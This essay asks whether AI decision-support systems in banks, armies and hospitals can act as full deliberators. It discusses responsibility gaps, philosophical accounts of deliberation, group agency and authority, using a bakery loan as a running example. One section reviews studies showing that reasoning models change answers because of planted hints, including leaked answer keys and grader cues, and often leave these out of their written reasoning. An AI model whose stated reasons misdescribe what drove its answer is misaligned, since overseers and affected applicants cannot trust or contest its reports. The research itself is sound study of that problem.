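# Whether AI decision-support systems can be full deliberators in a hierarchy

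## AI advice inside a chain of decisions

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives assessments, rankings or recommendations to a person who has the authority to decide. That person usually works in a hierarchy, an organisation such as a bank, army, hospital or ministry in which some members may decide questions for others and must answer to those above them. People in hierarchies have always acted on other people's thinking, and AI systems now do some of that thinking. Whether such a system can take the place of a human colleague is a question about action, authority and responsibility as much as about computers.

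For example, a bakery with two shops might ask its bank for a loan to open a third. A loan officer visits the shops, collects the accounts and prepares the application. An AI system rates the application. The branch manager decides whether to lend, and a credit committee at head office reviews the manager's decisions.

Because of the officer's work, the manager does not have to visit the bakery or add up the takings, and can take it as settled that the shops exist and the turnover in the file is correct. The officer also chooses what to include in the file, since most things have to be left out, and usually recommends a decision. If the manager rings to ask why the rent looks low, the officer can explain, go back and find out, or admit a mistake. The manager decides whether the bank lends, so the officer can stop weighing the matter and tell the baker. An officer who thinks a refusal is wrong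 will still deliver it. The committee sets the limits within which both of them act. It asks for reasons afterwards, and can cut a manager's lending limit if the reasons are poor.

The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, has advised that a loan officer's grading of a credit should generally be open to review by peers, superiors or a loan committee, preferably by people outside the lending side of the bank. The CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, ties the authority to approve a loan to the loan's size and complexity. Models have begun to appear in such rules too. The Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making* includes governance wording that calls for a bank to specify the powers and limits of each decision-maker and of any automated model. The OCC's *Comptroller's Handbook*, the guide for examiners of US national banks, has a June 2026 booklet on lending that lists automated credit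 approval alongside lending authorities and has a separate section on model risk management, so it covers systems that approve loans both with the people who have power to lend and with the models that may go wrong.

The system in the bakery case does part of the officer's job. It weighs the accounts and returns a rating the manager can use without repeating the work. A manager with forty files to review may well treat that rating as settled. The system also applies the committee's policy, which looks a little like deferring, and some systems can explain their output on request. The resemblance is weaker when a loan goes wrong. If the bakery fails, the committee can ask the officer and the manager why the bank lent, and can discipline either. The committee can order tests of the system or switch it off. It is unclear whether that amounts to calling the system to account, or whether the system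 ever stood behind its rating as the officer stood behind the application.

### Judges and advisors

Psychologists call the pair at the centre of this chain a judge-advisor system. The judge alone makes the decision, and the advisor offers input that the judge is free to ignore. The arrangement requires only that the judge has the final say, so the judge need not outrank the advisor. Experimenters usually assign the two roles at random in a laboratory and then measure how much the judge uses the advice.

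Advice here covers more than recommendations. The researchers Dalal and Bonaccio distinguish recommending an option, recommending against one, supplying neutral information, and helping the judge with the process of deciding. A credit score below the bank's usual cut-off works as a recommendation to refuse, even if the score's designers call it information.

Judges tend to discount advice that differs from their initial opinion. They also rely on advisors too little when a task seems easy and too much when it is hard, and they can become overconfident when they depend on the advisor for almost everything. This is a problem for the branch manager because the rating will influence the manager most on difficult applications, which the manager is least able to check.

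A machine can fill the advisor's role regardless of what kind of thing it is. In the late 1990s, Wilkins and colleagues treated the commanding officer as the judge and two military programs that filtered battlefield data, Raven and CoRaven, as the advisor. But the role leaves responsibility with the judge and does not require an advisor to answer for bad advice, which a loan officer has to do. It also leaves out the committee to which the judge must answer. Researchers have also found that people sometimes take advice to spread responsibility for a decision, and it is not clear that a manager can share blame with a rating.

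### From a score to a drafted decision

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand. Machine learning replaced much of that handwork with training on data. The resulting systems differ so much that, as Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. Claims about what an AI system can or cannot be in an organisation may likewise apply to only some kinds of system.

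Classifiers, models that sort cases into categories or give each case a number, are among the simplest decision-support systems. TD's *Our Strategy* describes a platform at the Canadian bank's car-finance arm that uses machine learning for credit adjudication, the judgement whether to grant a loan. Strictly, a model's score is decision support only if a person, such as a manager, reads it and then decides, because a score that the bank acts on directly is itself the decision.

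Hospitals convene tumour boards, committees of oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons who agree on a cancer patient's treatment. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, whose developers trained a neural network on physicians' past decisions. For a new patient, the system scores and ranks radiation, systemic therapy and surgery, and lists similar earlier cases. It does not give the physicians an account of what causes what, and even the developers would struggle to supply one.

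Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps with little human intervention, take on more of the work. In May 2026 TD launched one for mortgages and home-equity credit (TD 2026). It classifies the applicant's documents, extracts the key figures, calculates income, checks the results against selected policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter, the employee who judges the application. TD reports that in early results the agent cut this stage from an average of 15 hours to under three minutes, with greater accuracy. The underwriter still makes the decision, but the agent has already decided which discrepancies are worth including in the memo. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* describes the whole stage as finished before a person opens the file.

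Commercial lending is moving the same way. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score borrowers and draft loan memos before the bankers meet, often at banks that have not updated their rules. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania put its typical wait for a commercial loan at 30 to 60 days, and the headline of PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) puts the time with AI at 7 days. Armies have comparable products. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and social-media data. According to Palantir, users can ask it in plain English to clarify its recommendations.

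The AI system might return the bakery's application with a number on it, or with a draft letter to the baker and four pages setting out the case for refusal. The manager's formal position is the same in both cases, but the thinking left for the manager to do is quite different.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the rating is badly wrong, the manager follows it, and a sound business fails because it can't get a loan. This may be a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) introduced the term. It starts from the old condition that people are responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. A householder who burns the house down with a candle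 is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. Nobody in the building told it to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own parameters in use. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they cannot all be the result of bad workmanship. Matthias argued that in cases like this nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

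Only part of that applies to the bank. Developers can freeze a rating model after training, and a frozen model does not drift as the lift did. But Matthias gave a second reason, which applies even to a frozen model. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, and its programmers cannot check these line by line as they would ordinary code.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned; it acted for reasons, but bad ones. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could pick wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices its programmers did not foresee. The commanding officer sent it out, but if it truly chose its own target, the order did not determine who died. The remaining candidate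 is the machine itself, but Sparrow held that responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, such that people who punished the wrong machine would feel they had done a serious wrong. He thought no weapon then being designed was close to meeting this requirement. He concluded that sending such machines to fight would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone bear responsibility for the deaths in it.

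An obvious reply to both of them is to put a person at the end of the process. In lending, a rating has an effect only when a branch manager signs, and the manager knows the facts of the file, could have decided otherwise, and can lose the job over the decision. The manager seems to supply everything that was missing in the case of the lift.

Matthias addressed this reply in a footnote about a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. Matthias called it "the trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The program was meant for places without such an expert, and nobody would need it if an expert were always available. This argument is less convincing for a bank, which has plenty of managers and buys the system to save their time. But Matthias also observed that supervision fails when a machine has more information than its operator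 or processes too many variables too fast, and this problem does affect the bank. An underwriter who checked everything behind TD's three-minute memo would lose a good part of the fifteen hours saved.

Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term". After that, Sparrow expected combat to become so fast that people would be a handicap, and radio links to a human overseer to be an easy target. Loan decisions don't have to be made at that speed, so Sparrow's other example is more relevant to them. A fighter pilot sees icons on a display, which an AI has generated from radar and other sensors, marking each object as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision and fires. Sparrow asked whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong. A branch manager has more time than the pilot, but may know no more about the basis for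 the AI's advice.

Working conditions in organisations make the problem worse. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that employees who work with these systems generally keep final responsibility for their decisions, although they had no say in adopting the system and are expected to decide faster. They argue that people can fairly be held responsible only if they have the skill and knowledge to understand and question the system's output. Even people who are able to question it may not do so. The paper cites a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which participants had to catch faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well. All of them were complacent to some extent. Assessing a credit file is very different from a laboratory task, but any decent rating system will also make mistakes after building a good record.

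Several philosophers think the responsibility gap can be avoided or does not exist. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among its members. Bleher and Braun report Daniel Tigard's point that people routinely hold pet owners responsible for damage the owners could neither foresee nor directly control. Bleher and Braun themselves expect too many candidates for responsibility rather than none: the attending physician, the head physician, the hospital and the developers. They think a gap opens only when an organisation handles this surplus badly.

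These replies largely show that someone can be held responsible for the harm. A bank could announce that the manager answers for every loan decision, as owners answer for their dogs. The bank would then know whom to discipline, but the baker who asked why it refused the loan might still get no better reason than the rating.

### Two questions and four answers

The baker wants a commitment from the bank: somebody who has settled the question in a way that binds them to act on the answer, defend it, or revise it openly. When a machine has done much of the thinking, we can doubt whether an AI system can commit itself to anything, and also whether a human decision-maker can commit to the system's output. Either doubt can be justified without the other, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. A nurse can confidently vouch for a temperature reading although a thermometer commits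 itself to nothing. A junior analyst may be wholly committed to a forecast that the manager cannot follow and would be foolish to vouch for.

The most conservative view is that the system is a tool. The bank is responsible for using the system's rating, as it would be for using a spreadsheet, and the manager can commit to the rating after taking reasonable care over it. Sparrow accepted roughly this view of the weapons of 2007, which were still comparable to long-range artillery. The view becomes harder to defend as the system starts to select the evidence and draft the reasons.

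Others see the system as part of a deliberative process but not as an agent, someone who acts. On this view, the bakery's loan results from an extended piece of reasoning, done partly by people and partly by software. Marinus Ferreira calls such arrangements a "division of deliberative labour" and, in *Inscrutable processes*, extends the idea to guidance from algorithms. In another paper, Ferreira uses "co-production" for Kirsten Martin's account of how humans and algorithms jointly make decisions. The system commits to nothing here, and the manager has the difficult task of making a conclusion their own without having seen all of the reasoning.

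A bank might also treat the system like a committee member without deciding what it really is. It could fix how much weight the system's rating carries and require the manager to answer an adverse rating in writing. The digital tumour board lends itself to this treatment because it scores the same options that the human board debates. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) wants banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors, and who can intervene. These questions also fit the comparison with a human member, since a sensible bank asks them about a new loan officer. But a human member's seat comes with duties, and a bank can give a system the seat without being sure that anything in it can take on those duties.

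The boldest view is that an AI system could be a full deliberator, one that can deliberate, defer and be deferred to, stand by a conclusion and answer challenges to it. Someone can hold this view about possible systems while denying that any system banks now use qualifies. Whether a system could qualify depends largely on what deliberation requires. Sparrow's test for machine responsibility, a capacity for morally serious suffering, would set a very high standard, and Sparrow did not believe machines would ever meet it. Standing by a credit rating may require less than being responsible for a war crime. If a system could stand by its rating, the credit committee reviewing the bakery's loan could question the system as well as the people involved, and the manager would have a colleague responsible for its own mistakes.

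## What it takes to be a deliberator

Deliberation is weighing considerations to settle what to do or believe. Philosophers disagree about how much must go on inside a person, animal or machine for it to deliberate. A chess program qualifies under the least demanding view, but a dog does not qualify under the most demanding one. Whether a bank's rating system could be a colleague therefore depends on which view the bank accepts.

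### From comparing options to endorsing reasons

On a thin functional account, a process deliberates if it compares options against a goal and selects the best one on that basis. The route finder in the loan officer's car qualifies. The account leaves out where the goal came from and whether the process could question it. It also stops at selection, although much of a decision's use in a bank comes later.

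In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people form intentions in advance because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has a partial plan and must still work out how to get to the airport. A plan to meet a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so the traveller weighs only the taxi and the bus. Plans have to be consistent with each other and with the planner's beliefs, and the planner has to work out the means in time to carry them out.

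Plans also have to be fairly stable. Suppose a theatre-goer arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. The concert down the road might now be better, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements. For Bratman, reconsidering is worthwhile only if the gain from changing the plan outweighs that time and disruption. Nobody can work this out every time, so people rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run effects. If a branch manager approved the bakery's loan on Monday, a slight rise in the price of flour on Tuesday is not reason enough to reopen the file, because the baker may already have signed a lease.

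Bratman also had artificial planners in mind, and conjectured that a somewhat different theory of when to stick to a plan might suit them. So his account doesn't limit planning to humans. But a planner could meet all of the account's conditions without being obliged to explain itself to anyone.

Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) that to believe something is to have settled the question of whether it is true, and to intend something is to have settled whether to do it. In her view, part of believing or intending something is being open to questions from other people, who can ask for one's reasons and point out inconsistencies. Someone who supposes something for the sake of argument does not owe the same answers.

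Only reasons that bear on a question can settle it. Hieronymi imagines a terrible liar whose life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent. This witness has an excellent reason to want to believe in the butler's innocence, but that reason has no bearing on who did it. The witness could investigate in the hope of finding evidence of innocence, or take a hypothetical belief-inducing pill, but cannot believe the butler is innocent simply because it would help. Likewise, a manager who would earn a bonus by believing in the bakery cannot believe in it simply to get the bonus. Hieronymi says much less than Bratman about how decisions fit together over time.

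In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard holds that human beings, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse to believe or act and ask whether it is really a reason. On her view, to call something a reason is to say that it has survived this scrutiny. Deliberation also requires a conception of oneself, because people choose among their desires on a principle that they regard as an expression of who they are. For example, a bank manager who thinks of the job as looking after depositors' money may turn down a likeable applicant on that principle.

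This explains well why a decision belongs to the person who made it, but it is less clear that reflection can do everything Korsgaard wants. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked why the reflective self has to decide anything when it could just watch, and why it must decide for reasons. Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, objects that being able to observe something does not give us control over it. If we control ourselves by observing our thoughts and then acting on them, we are relying on an intentional action, and our responsibility for intentional actions was what needed explaining. A defender of reflection can reply that it is a special activity, unlike ordinary action, but Hieronymi then asks why this activity should make us responsible when the original judgement did not.

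The objection is a good argument against treating reflection as the source of responsibility, but it doesn't refute the more modest idea that someone who can examine their own grounds will deliberate better. The dispute also affects what we should look for in an AI system. If Korsgaard is right, we need to know whether the system has the right sort of relation to itself, whereas on Hieronymi's view we can start by asking whether it settles anything.

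### Five conditions

A colleague in a hierarchy has to do more than any one of these accounts demands. A full deliberator should meet five conditions:

1. It responds to reasons: its answer changes when the considerations that bear on the question change.
2. It settles a question, so that it and others can go on to the next one.
3. It can defer and be deferred to, taking some questions as settled by others and settling some for them.
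4. It stands by its answer: it acts on the answer, defends it, or revises it openly.
5. It can meet a challenge, by giving its reasons and changing its answer if they turn out to be bad.

This list is a working standard, chosen to fit what a loan officer or a military staff officer does for the people around them. None of the philosophers discussed here proposes it, and each would object to some of it.

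The thin account is right that the first two conditions are enough for deliberation. A castaway deciding where to build a shelter is surely deliberating, with nobody to defer to and nobody to object. The last three conditions are therefore requirements for a *full* deliberator, one who can work among others. Bratman's planner could be a castaway too. Standing by an answer resembles Bratman's stability, but a plan can be stable without the planner being ready to defend it to anyone.

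Hieronymi would dispute the first condition, since people sometimes settle a question for no reason. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Hieronymi compares answering "no reason" to answering "none" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. The question still applies, and "none" is a good answer to it. For the same reason, Hieronymi would weaken the fifth condition to require only that a person be open to the demand for reasons, not that they be good at meeting it.

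Korsgaard would find the first condition too weak, because something could respond to reasons without endorsing them. She also quotes Kant's remark that we cannot conceive of a faculty of reason that knowingly takes its judgements from outside, which makes deference harder to account for. On this view, an officer can still follow the credit committee's policy, but only on a principle the officer accepts.

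The challenge condition matters most to followers of Jürgen Habermas, who hold that a speaker implicitly claims a statement is true, appropriate and sincere, and that a listener may contest any of the three. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots do not make these claims in the way human speakers do, because they have no experience of the world, no shared social life with their listeners and no inner states to be sincere about. Monti thinks a system that could show which training sources lay behind its output would narrow this gap but not close it. The argument about truth looks weaker for a system that can open the bakery's bank statements and check a figure, though the argument about sincerity does not depend on what the system can look up.

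### Thermostats, chess engines and loan models

Machines are most likely to meet the first two conditions, responding to reasons and settling a question, but a thermostat meets neither. It turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. The temperature does bear on whether to heat the room, but the thermostat can't weigh it against anything else. If someone holds a candle under it, it will leave the heating off in a cold room, because it can't take the candle into account. It also doesn't settle whether to heat the room, because its switch only follows the temperature and it carries no answer forward.

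A chess engine does much better. It compares a vast number of continuations and changes its move in response to a threat to its queen. It deliberates by the thin account, and within the game it responds to reasons about as well as anything could. It cannot consider reasons outside the game, such as that its opponent is a discouraged eight-year-old who would benefit from a win. It settles on a move, but a typical engine searches again after each reply. It may reuse stored calculations, but it does not commit to its earlier plan as Bratman's traveller does.

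The loan classifier is a worse candidate than the chess engine. Its score changes with the bakery's turnover, so it responds to some things that bear on repayment. But it may respond just as readily to something that merely correlated with repayment in old files, and it can't take in facts outside its inputs, such as six months of roadworks in front of the new shop. It also estimates risk without comparing lending with refusing. A manager decides whether to lend, or the committee sets a cut-off. So the classifier fails even the thin account. The digital tumour board from the breast-cancer clinic comes a little closer because it ranks treatments, though it bases the ranking on physicians' past choices.

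A junior analyst at the bank passes both tests. The analyst revises the sales forecast when told about the roadworks, then settles on a figure and uses it to work out whether the bakery can afford the repayments. Most of this will be routine. *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit, 2024) describes how deliberation can keep "standby" control over habit. Someone cycling home without thinking is still under deliberation's control if they would notice a wrong turn and start thinking about how to correct it. The same applies to the analyst's fortieth file of the week, as long as the analyst would still stop at a strange figure.

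### Can a company deliberate?

The bank itself is a harder case. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that "the bank decided to lend" is often not shorthand for what its employees decided. On their account, an agent is anything that has goals and a picture of how things are, and acts on that picture to achieve its goals. A group can be organised to do all this, and its view can differ from its members' views.

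Their main argument uses what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
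| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge B thinks there was a contract but no breach, and Judge C thinks the defendant did what the document forbade but the document was not a valid contract. Yet if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it holds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it but is not liable. No judge believes that combination, and the law rules it out.

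List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For questions connected like these, no procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers while accepting any consistent views the members may hold, giving every member the same influence, and treating every question by the same rule. A group must therefore give up at least one of these requirements. The court can vote on the two grounds and let the law determine the result, and so find the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. Or it can vote only on liability, find for the defendant, and have trouble explaining why. Groups can also take a trial vote and, if it conflicts with an earlier decision, change one or the other.

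The bank's credit committee faces the same problem if it lends only when both the business and the security are sound. To give the baker coherent reasons, the bank must be ready to reach conclusions that most of the committee would reject. This gives the bank something like a view of its own, which can settle a question for everyone who works there.

Pettit distinguishes a "team of deliberators", who argue with one another in their own names, from a "deliberative team", who deliberate together in the name of the group. Members can also stop deliberating and start bargaining. In Pettit's example, people on a beach form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer, and a tall man bargains by saying he will help only if he gets the glory of going in front. A committee member who offers a vote for the bakery's loan in return for a vote on another client is also bargaining, and a loan approved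 this way does not show that the bank responded to reasons about the bakery.

So a well-run company can pass both tests even though no single mind does its reflecting. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that an AI system can't deliberate because no mind inside it reflects. The people who do a company's reasoning can already deliberate, and a language model has no such people among its parts.

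### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reasoning language model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Unlike the loan classifier, it can take in almost anything a user types. If the manager mentions the roadworks, the model may well discuss lost trade in its working and suggest a later start to the repayments. The working appears to show the model responding to reasons, though it might only accompany an answer that the model reached in some other way.

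Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the computation that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Most of the experiments address two of these, namely whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer and whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

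Experimenters usually test for omissions by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

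Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose files anyone can download), 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The overall rate was 69.7% when one language model judged the transcripts and 82.6% when keyword rules and a panel of three models judged them, so the rate depends a good deal on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to using more explicit hints.

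How often the hint was acknowledged in the working also depended on the type of hint. The rate was only 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorisation. Another hint gave the letter that the automatic grader expected. For Hieronymi, this would be a reason to write down that letter but not, by itself, a reason to believe the answer. A model that switches to that letter may be responding to the wrong kind of reason, although it could also be treating the grader as good evidence of the right answer.

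The models' final answers omit more than their reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces from Young's models but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A manager who reads only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

Models can also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. For example, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats unstated biases of this general kind as rationalisation after the fact, and finds that reasoning models are generally less prone to this than other models, but still do it.

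Other experiments alter the model's written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly. They corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model relies on its written reasoning, the mistake should carry through to the answer. This happened in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics, 22.3% on a general knowledge exam and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The corruptions differed between these sets, which makes the rates hard to compare, so Jia and Mu also altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, where the mistake carried through 64.5% of the time. The pattern held for a second small model, but a third model, specially trained for reasoning, was much less likely to carry the mistakes through.

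A low number here is ambiguous. An accountant will also ignore an obvious slip in a column of figures, which doesn't show that the accountant never uses the column. But an accountant would normally mention the slip. In the school mathematics, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, by the study's main method of classification.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three models' written reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. They kept only problems on which the reasoning improved the answer. Typically, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer, after 13 to 23% of the text for one model and 43 to 68% for another. The models had often favoured a different answer and dropped it before that point. They then went on writing, and often appeared to double-check,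 with almost no effect on the answer. On hard competition mathematics, changing a fifth of the numbers before that point left one model's answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it.

The "commitment" in that title means only that the model's answer has stopped changing. This is some evidence that the model settles a question, at least within a single run, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps to its answer afterwards.

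In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models using probes, small programs trained to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before the model's text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probes and from the text improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between them, where zero means that they improve at the same rate, was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on the easier questions and still 0.227 on the harder ones.

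Boppana and colleagues also found that changes of direction in the text occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes showed a large shift. This can be reconciled with the idle double-checking that Scalena and colleagues found, because a response can contain a real change of mind and, later, a good deal of empty rechecking. Boppana and colleagues also had mixed results on whether the changes in the text and the probe shifts coincided step by step.

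The experiments suggest that a model's answer depends more on its written working when the question is hard for the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) briefly reviews other research with a similar finding, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. This would be mildly good news for the branch manager, who most needs a reliable account of the reasoning on difficult applications. But it also means that a wrong figure early in the working is more likely to end up in the recommendation. These tests used questions with known answers, often on small models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current commercial system would judge a bakery's application.

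### What unfaithful reasoning would show

If a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, a reader can't use it to find out why the model gave its answer. For example, a bank's memo might attribute a rejection to the applicant's rent when the applicant's address led to it. An auditor who read a thousand such memos could wrongly conclude that the bank never considers addresses.

A model can respond to reasons even if its written working does not reflect how it reached its answer. For example, a model that ignores a corrupted step in its working and still gets the sum right is responding to the numbers in the question. The better test of whether it responds to reasons is to change the facts and see whether the answer changes as it should. Faithful working does not show that a system deliberates either, since a spreadsheet can display every formula that produced its total without weighing anything.

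People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Korsgaard allows for such errors, since she denies that we have certain knowledge of our own minds, and so does Hieronymi, who notes that someone can be sincere but mistaken about why they acted. On Hieronymi's account the shoppers remain answerable because they did settle which pair to take. Korsgaard's account requires more, because reflection could hardly give people reasons if it never affected what they did.

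So if misreporting its reasons were enough to disqualify a language model, it would disqualify the analyst too. But the analyst's stated reason is useful even when it misdescribes how the analyst reached the recommendation. If the analyst blames the rent and the baker then negotiates a lower one, the manager can fairly expect a new recommendation, and can complain if none comes. A model might instead repeat its recommendation and give a different reason. The manager would then have been disputing a reason that had no influence on the rating.

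## How members of a hierarchy defer, and where an AI system fits

A full deliberator must be able to defer, which means treating some questions as settled by others. Members of a hierarchy defer both about what to do and about what is true. For example, the branch manager defers to the credit committee when it forbids lending to food businesses without a guarantee, and to a surveyor who reports that the roof of the baker's new shop is sound.

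The difference matters when the manager disagrees. A manager can think the guarantee rule is silly and still ask the baker for a guarantee, but nobody can accept the surveyor's finding and still believe that the roof leaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws the same distinction between practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, and theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe.

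A credit rating is the same kind of input as the surveyor's report, because it estimates how likely the bakery is to repay. The committee can order managers to refuse every application below a certain score, but then the managers are obeying the committee, which has to defend the cut-off. An output that reads "decline" is harder to classify, because it combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk the bank should take. A manager who means to accept only the estimate can easily end up accepting both.

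### Raz and Simon on authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person has authority over another. According to his "normal justification thesis", the usual way to justify authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have by following someone's directives than by relying on their own judgement. A branch manager already has reason not to let the bank lend too much to one trade. The committee can see every branch's loans and the manager can't, so the manager will avoid that danger more reliably by keeping to the committee's limits. Raz added that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. The committee would have no authority over whom the manager marries, for example, even if it could choose better than the manager.

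Raz also held that a directive pre-empts other reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed against them. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. If they then weigh the ruling against their original arguments, they count those arguments twice, because the arbitrator has already considered them. They also lose the benefit of going to arbitration. But a directive may replace only some reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a workplace manager's instruction overrides an employee's thought that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the thought that the task is dangerous or immoral.

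The normal justification thesis doesn't require the authority to be a person. If managers make better loans by following the AI system, the system might have authority over them. Raz did require that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A bank may find this condition easier to meet for a system than for a person, since it can run the system on ten thousand old loans and count the mistakes. It is harder to know whether the system will do as well after interest rates double.

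Stephen Darwall raises a deeper objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), arguing that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that they have authority. For example, a person might save more money by doing what a shrewd neighbour suggests, but the neighbour has no right to be obeyed and no grounds for complaint if the person ignores the advice. For Darwall, part of having authority over people is that they are accountable to you. On this view, accuracy alone could never give a rating system authority.

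Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, was more interested in how authority works than in what justifies it. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he wrote that a subordinate accepts authority by letting another person's decision guide their behaviour, whatever the subordinate thinks of the decision's merits. Simon also remarked that reasoning needs premises, which must include both values to achieve and facts about the world (quoted in Spender's *Simon and Knight*, 2024). An organisation supplies many of these premises. The committee gives the manager a value, such as how much risk to accept, and the officer supplies facts about the bakery.

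People accept such premises only within limits, which Simon called a "zone of acceptance". He adapted the idea from Chester Barnard's "zone of indifference", according to Wikiwand's article *Administrative Behavior*. A loan officer will rewrite an application or visit a shop without asking why, but will not forge the applicant's signature.

In Simon's sense of authority, a subordinate can also have authority over a superior. His book *Administrative Behavior* gives the example of an executive who accepts a secretary's recommendation about filing cabinets without re-examining it, and so accepts the secretary's authority. By that standard, a manager who copies the system's rating into the decision is under the system's authority, whether or not anyone intended this.

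### Who may reopen the question

We can describe any of these relations by three features: which question one party settles, for whom, and who may reopen it.

| Who settles it | Question | For whom | Who may reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit committee | On what terms may a branch lend? | Managers and officers | The committee |
| Loan officer | Is the bakery's turnover as stated? | The manager | The manager, or the officer on finding a mistake |
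| Manager | Will the bank lend to this bakery? | The officer and the baker | The manager, or the committee on review |
| AI system | How likely is the bakery to repay? | The manager, if the manager accepts the rating | The manager, unless the committee forbids it |

In the second row, the officer both settles the question and can reopen it. The system appears only once in the last row, and someone else has to notice when its rating needs another look.

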